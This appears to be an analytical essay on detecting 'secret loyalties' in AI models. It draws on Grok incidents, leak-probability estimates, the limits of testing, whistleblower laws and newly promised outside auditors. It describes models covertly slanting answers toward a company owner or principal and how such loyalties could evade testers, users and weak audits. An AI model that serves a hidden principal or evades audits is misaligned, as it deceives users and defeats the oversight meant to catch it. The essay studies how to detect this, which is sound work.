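| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions | Users of X, within hours | Someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. |
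| Early July | Grok praised Hitler in public replies | Users of X, within a day | An update brought back old instructions for 16 hours |
| Mid-July | Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions | Users who watched its searches, within about two days of its release | The model had inferred that it should agree with its company |

The February case most resembles a secret loyalty, because the instruction protected the company's owner and users were not meant to see it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said publicly that a new employee had made the change and the company had reversed it. After the May case, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's replies at all hours.

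The mid-July case matches one described in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, in which a deployed model consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If xAI's explanation is correct, nobody caused this on purpose, and the behaviour falls outside the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. However, users could see what Grok searched for but not why, so a deliberate change would have looked the same to them as an accident.

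In all four cases, people outside the company raised the alarm. The number of insiders who knew made little difference, and in February and May it may have been as low as one. If one person knows and p is 1%, the formula gives a 2% chance of a leak in two years, yet both changes became public within days.

Users might not notice a secret loyalty as quickly as they noticed the May change to Grok. That change affected many replies, which Grok posted on a public website where thousands of people could compare them. Most conversations with AI models are private, so a person who received one slanted answer would have nothing to compare it with and might reasonably take it for an ordinary error.

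The rarity of the behaviour matters even more. If an altered model acts on its loyalty in one conversation out of ten million, testers who hold 100,000 random conversations have only a 1% chance of seeing it. A billion conversations with the public would include about 100 cases, but these would be spread among about 100 strangers. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on likely principals, just as regulators could have improved theirs by testing more diesel cars on the road, but testers still have to guess roughly what they are looking for.

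The change was also unusually easy to find because it was made in the system prompt, which is text that users persuaded Grok to repeat. A disposition acquired in training is not written down anywhere in the model for it to repeat.

Users of a hosted model also hold less evidence than Volkswagen drivers, who each had a copy of the software in their car. A company that runs its model on its own computers sends users only the answers and can replace the model overnight. Models that anyone can download are easier to investigate because researchers can keep a copy and examine it years later with better methods.

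The four cases suffer from selection bias as well, since a more careful change to the same chatbot would be missing from the table.

### Where a worried employee could turn

Since the OpenAI dispute, lawmakers have given employees of AI companies some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The staff must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

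A secret loyalty might not qualify, because a model that slanted its advice towards one executive could do great political harm without any single incident of that size. The person who found the change might also be an engineer with no formal responsibility for risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, so the gap matters most if the loyalty breaks no other law. No court has considered a secret loyalty, so it is unclear whether one would.

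SB 53 is more useful in determining who receives a complaint. Large developers must let covered staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share those concerns with their directors and officers every quarter. If a complaint accuses a director or officer, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A similar rule at Volkswagen and Wirecard might have gotten complaints past the people they accused, though it would not help if most of the leadership were involved.

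The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports that a developer of general-purpose models has broken the AI Act. EU law has protected people who make such reports from retaliation since August 2026. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but might find it hard to enforce that protection against an American employer.

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, has not become law, but it would go further. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports about a model that served a foreign government would clearly be covered. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights, which would directly address the problem at OpenAI.

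Neither SB 53 nor the American bill is designed to protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper, although journalists did more than regulators to expose Tuskegee and Wirecard. Unlike the False Claims Act, they also don't offer whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. The evidence on unemployment benefits suggests that people report more when dismissal costs them less, so these laws probably raise p, but how much they raise it for a secret this serious is unknown.

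### The outside auditors

The newest development in discovery by outsiders came on 3 December 2026, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each promised to set up a safety team and appoint an outside auditor for its models by the end of the year. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) reported the same January date on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

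Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord behind these commitments as nonbinding. The announced controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that they do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. A secretly loyal model could pass the check on system access, because it might act only through the answers users ask for.

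Even a mediocre auditor could make exposure more likely if the job included looking for hidden loyalties. Five people, each with a p of 1%, have a 10% chance of leaking within two years. Better legal protection that doubled p would raise this to 18%. A yearly audit with a 10% chance of finding the change would raise the combined chance of a leak or discovery to 27%, even if p stayed at 1%.

An auditor's chance of success depends on what the company has to show and who can check it. For a check equivalent to asking Wirecard's banks directly, the auditor would need access to the model and to the original records of who changed it, rather than a summary prepared by the people under examination. The auditor would also need to report to someone who was not a possible principal, meaning a person whom the secret loyalty might serve. An accord overseen by the White House would have difficulty meeting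 that requirement, since the LessWrong post includes senior American officials among the possible principals.

A weak audit could leave the public worse off than no audit, as the SEC's examinations of Madoff did. Even if the auditor had never looked for a secret loyalty, the company could truthfully tell its customers that an outsider had checked the model's safety.
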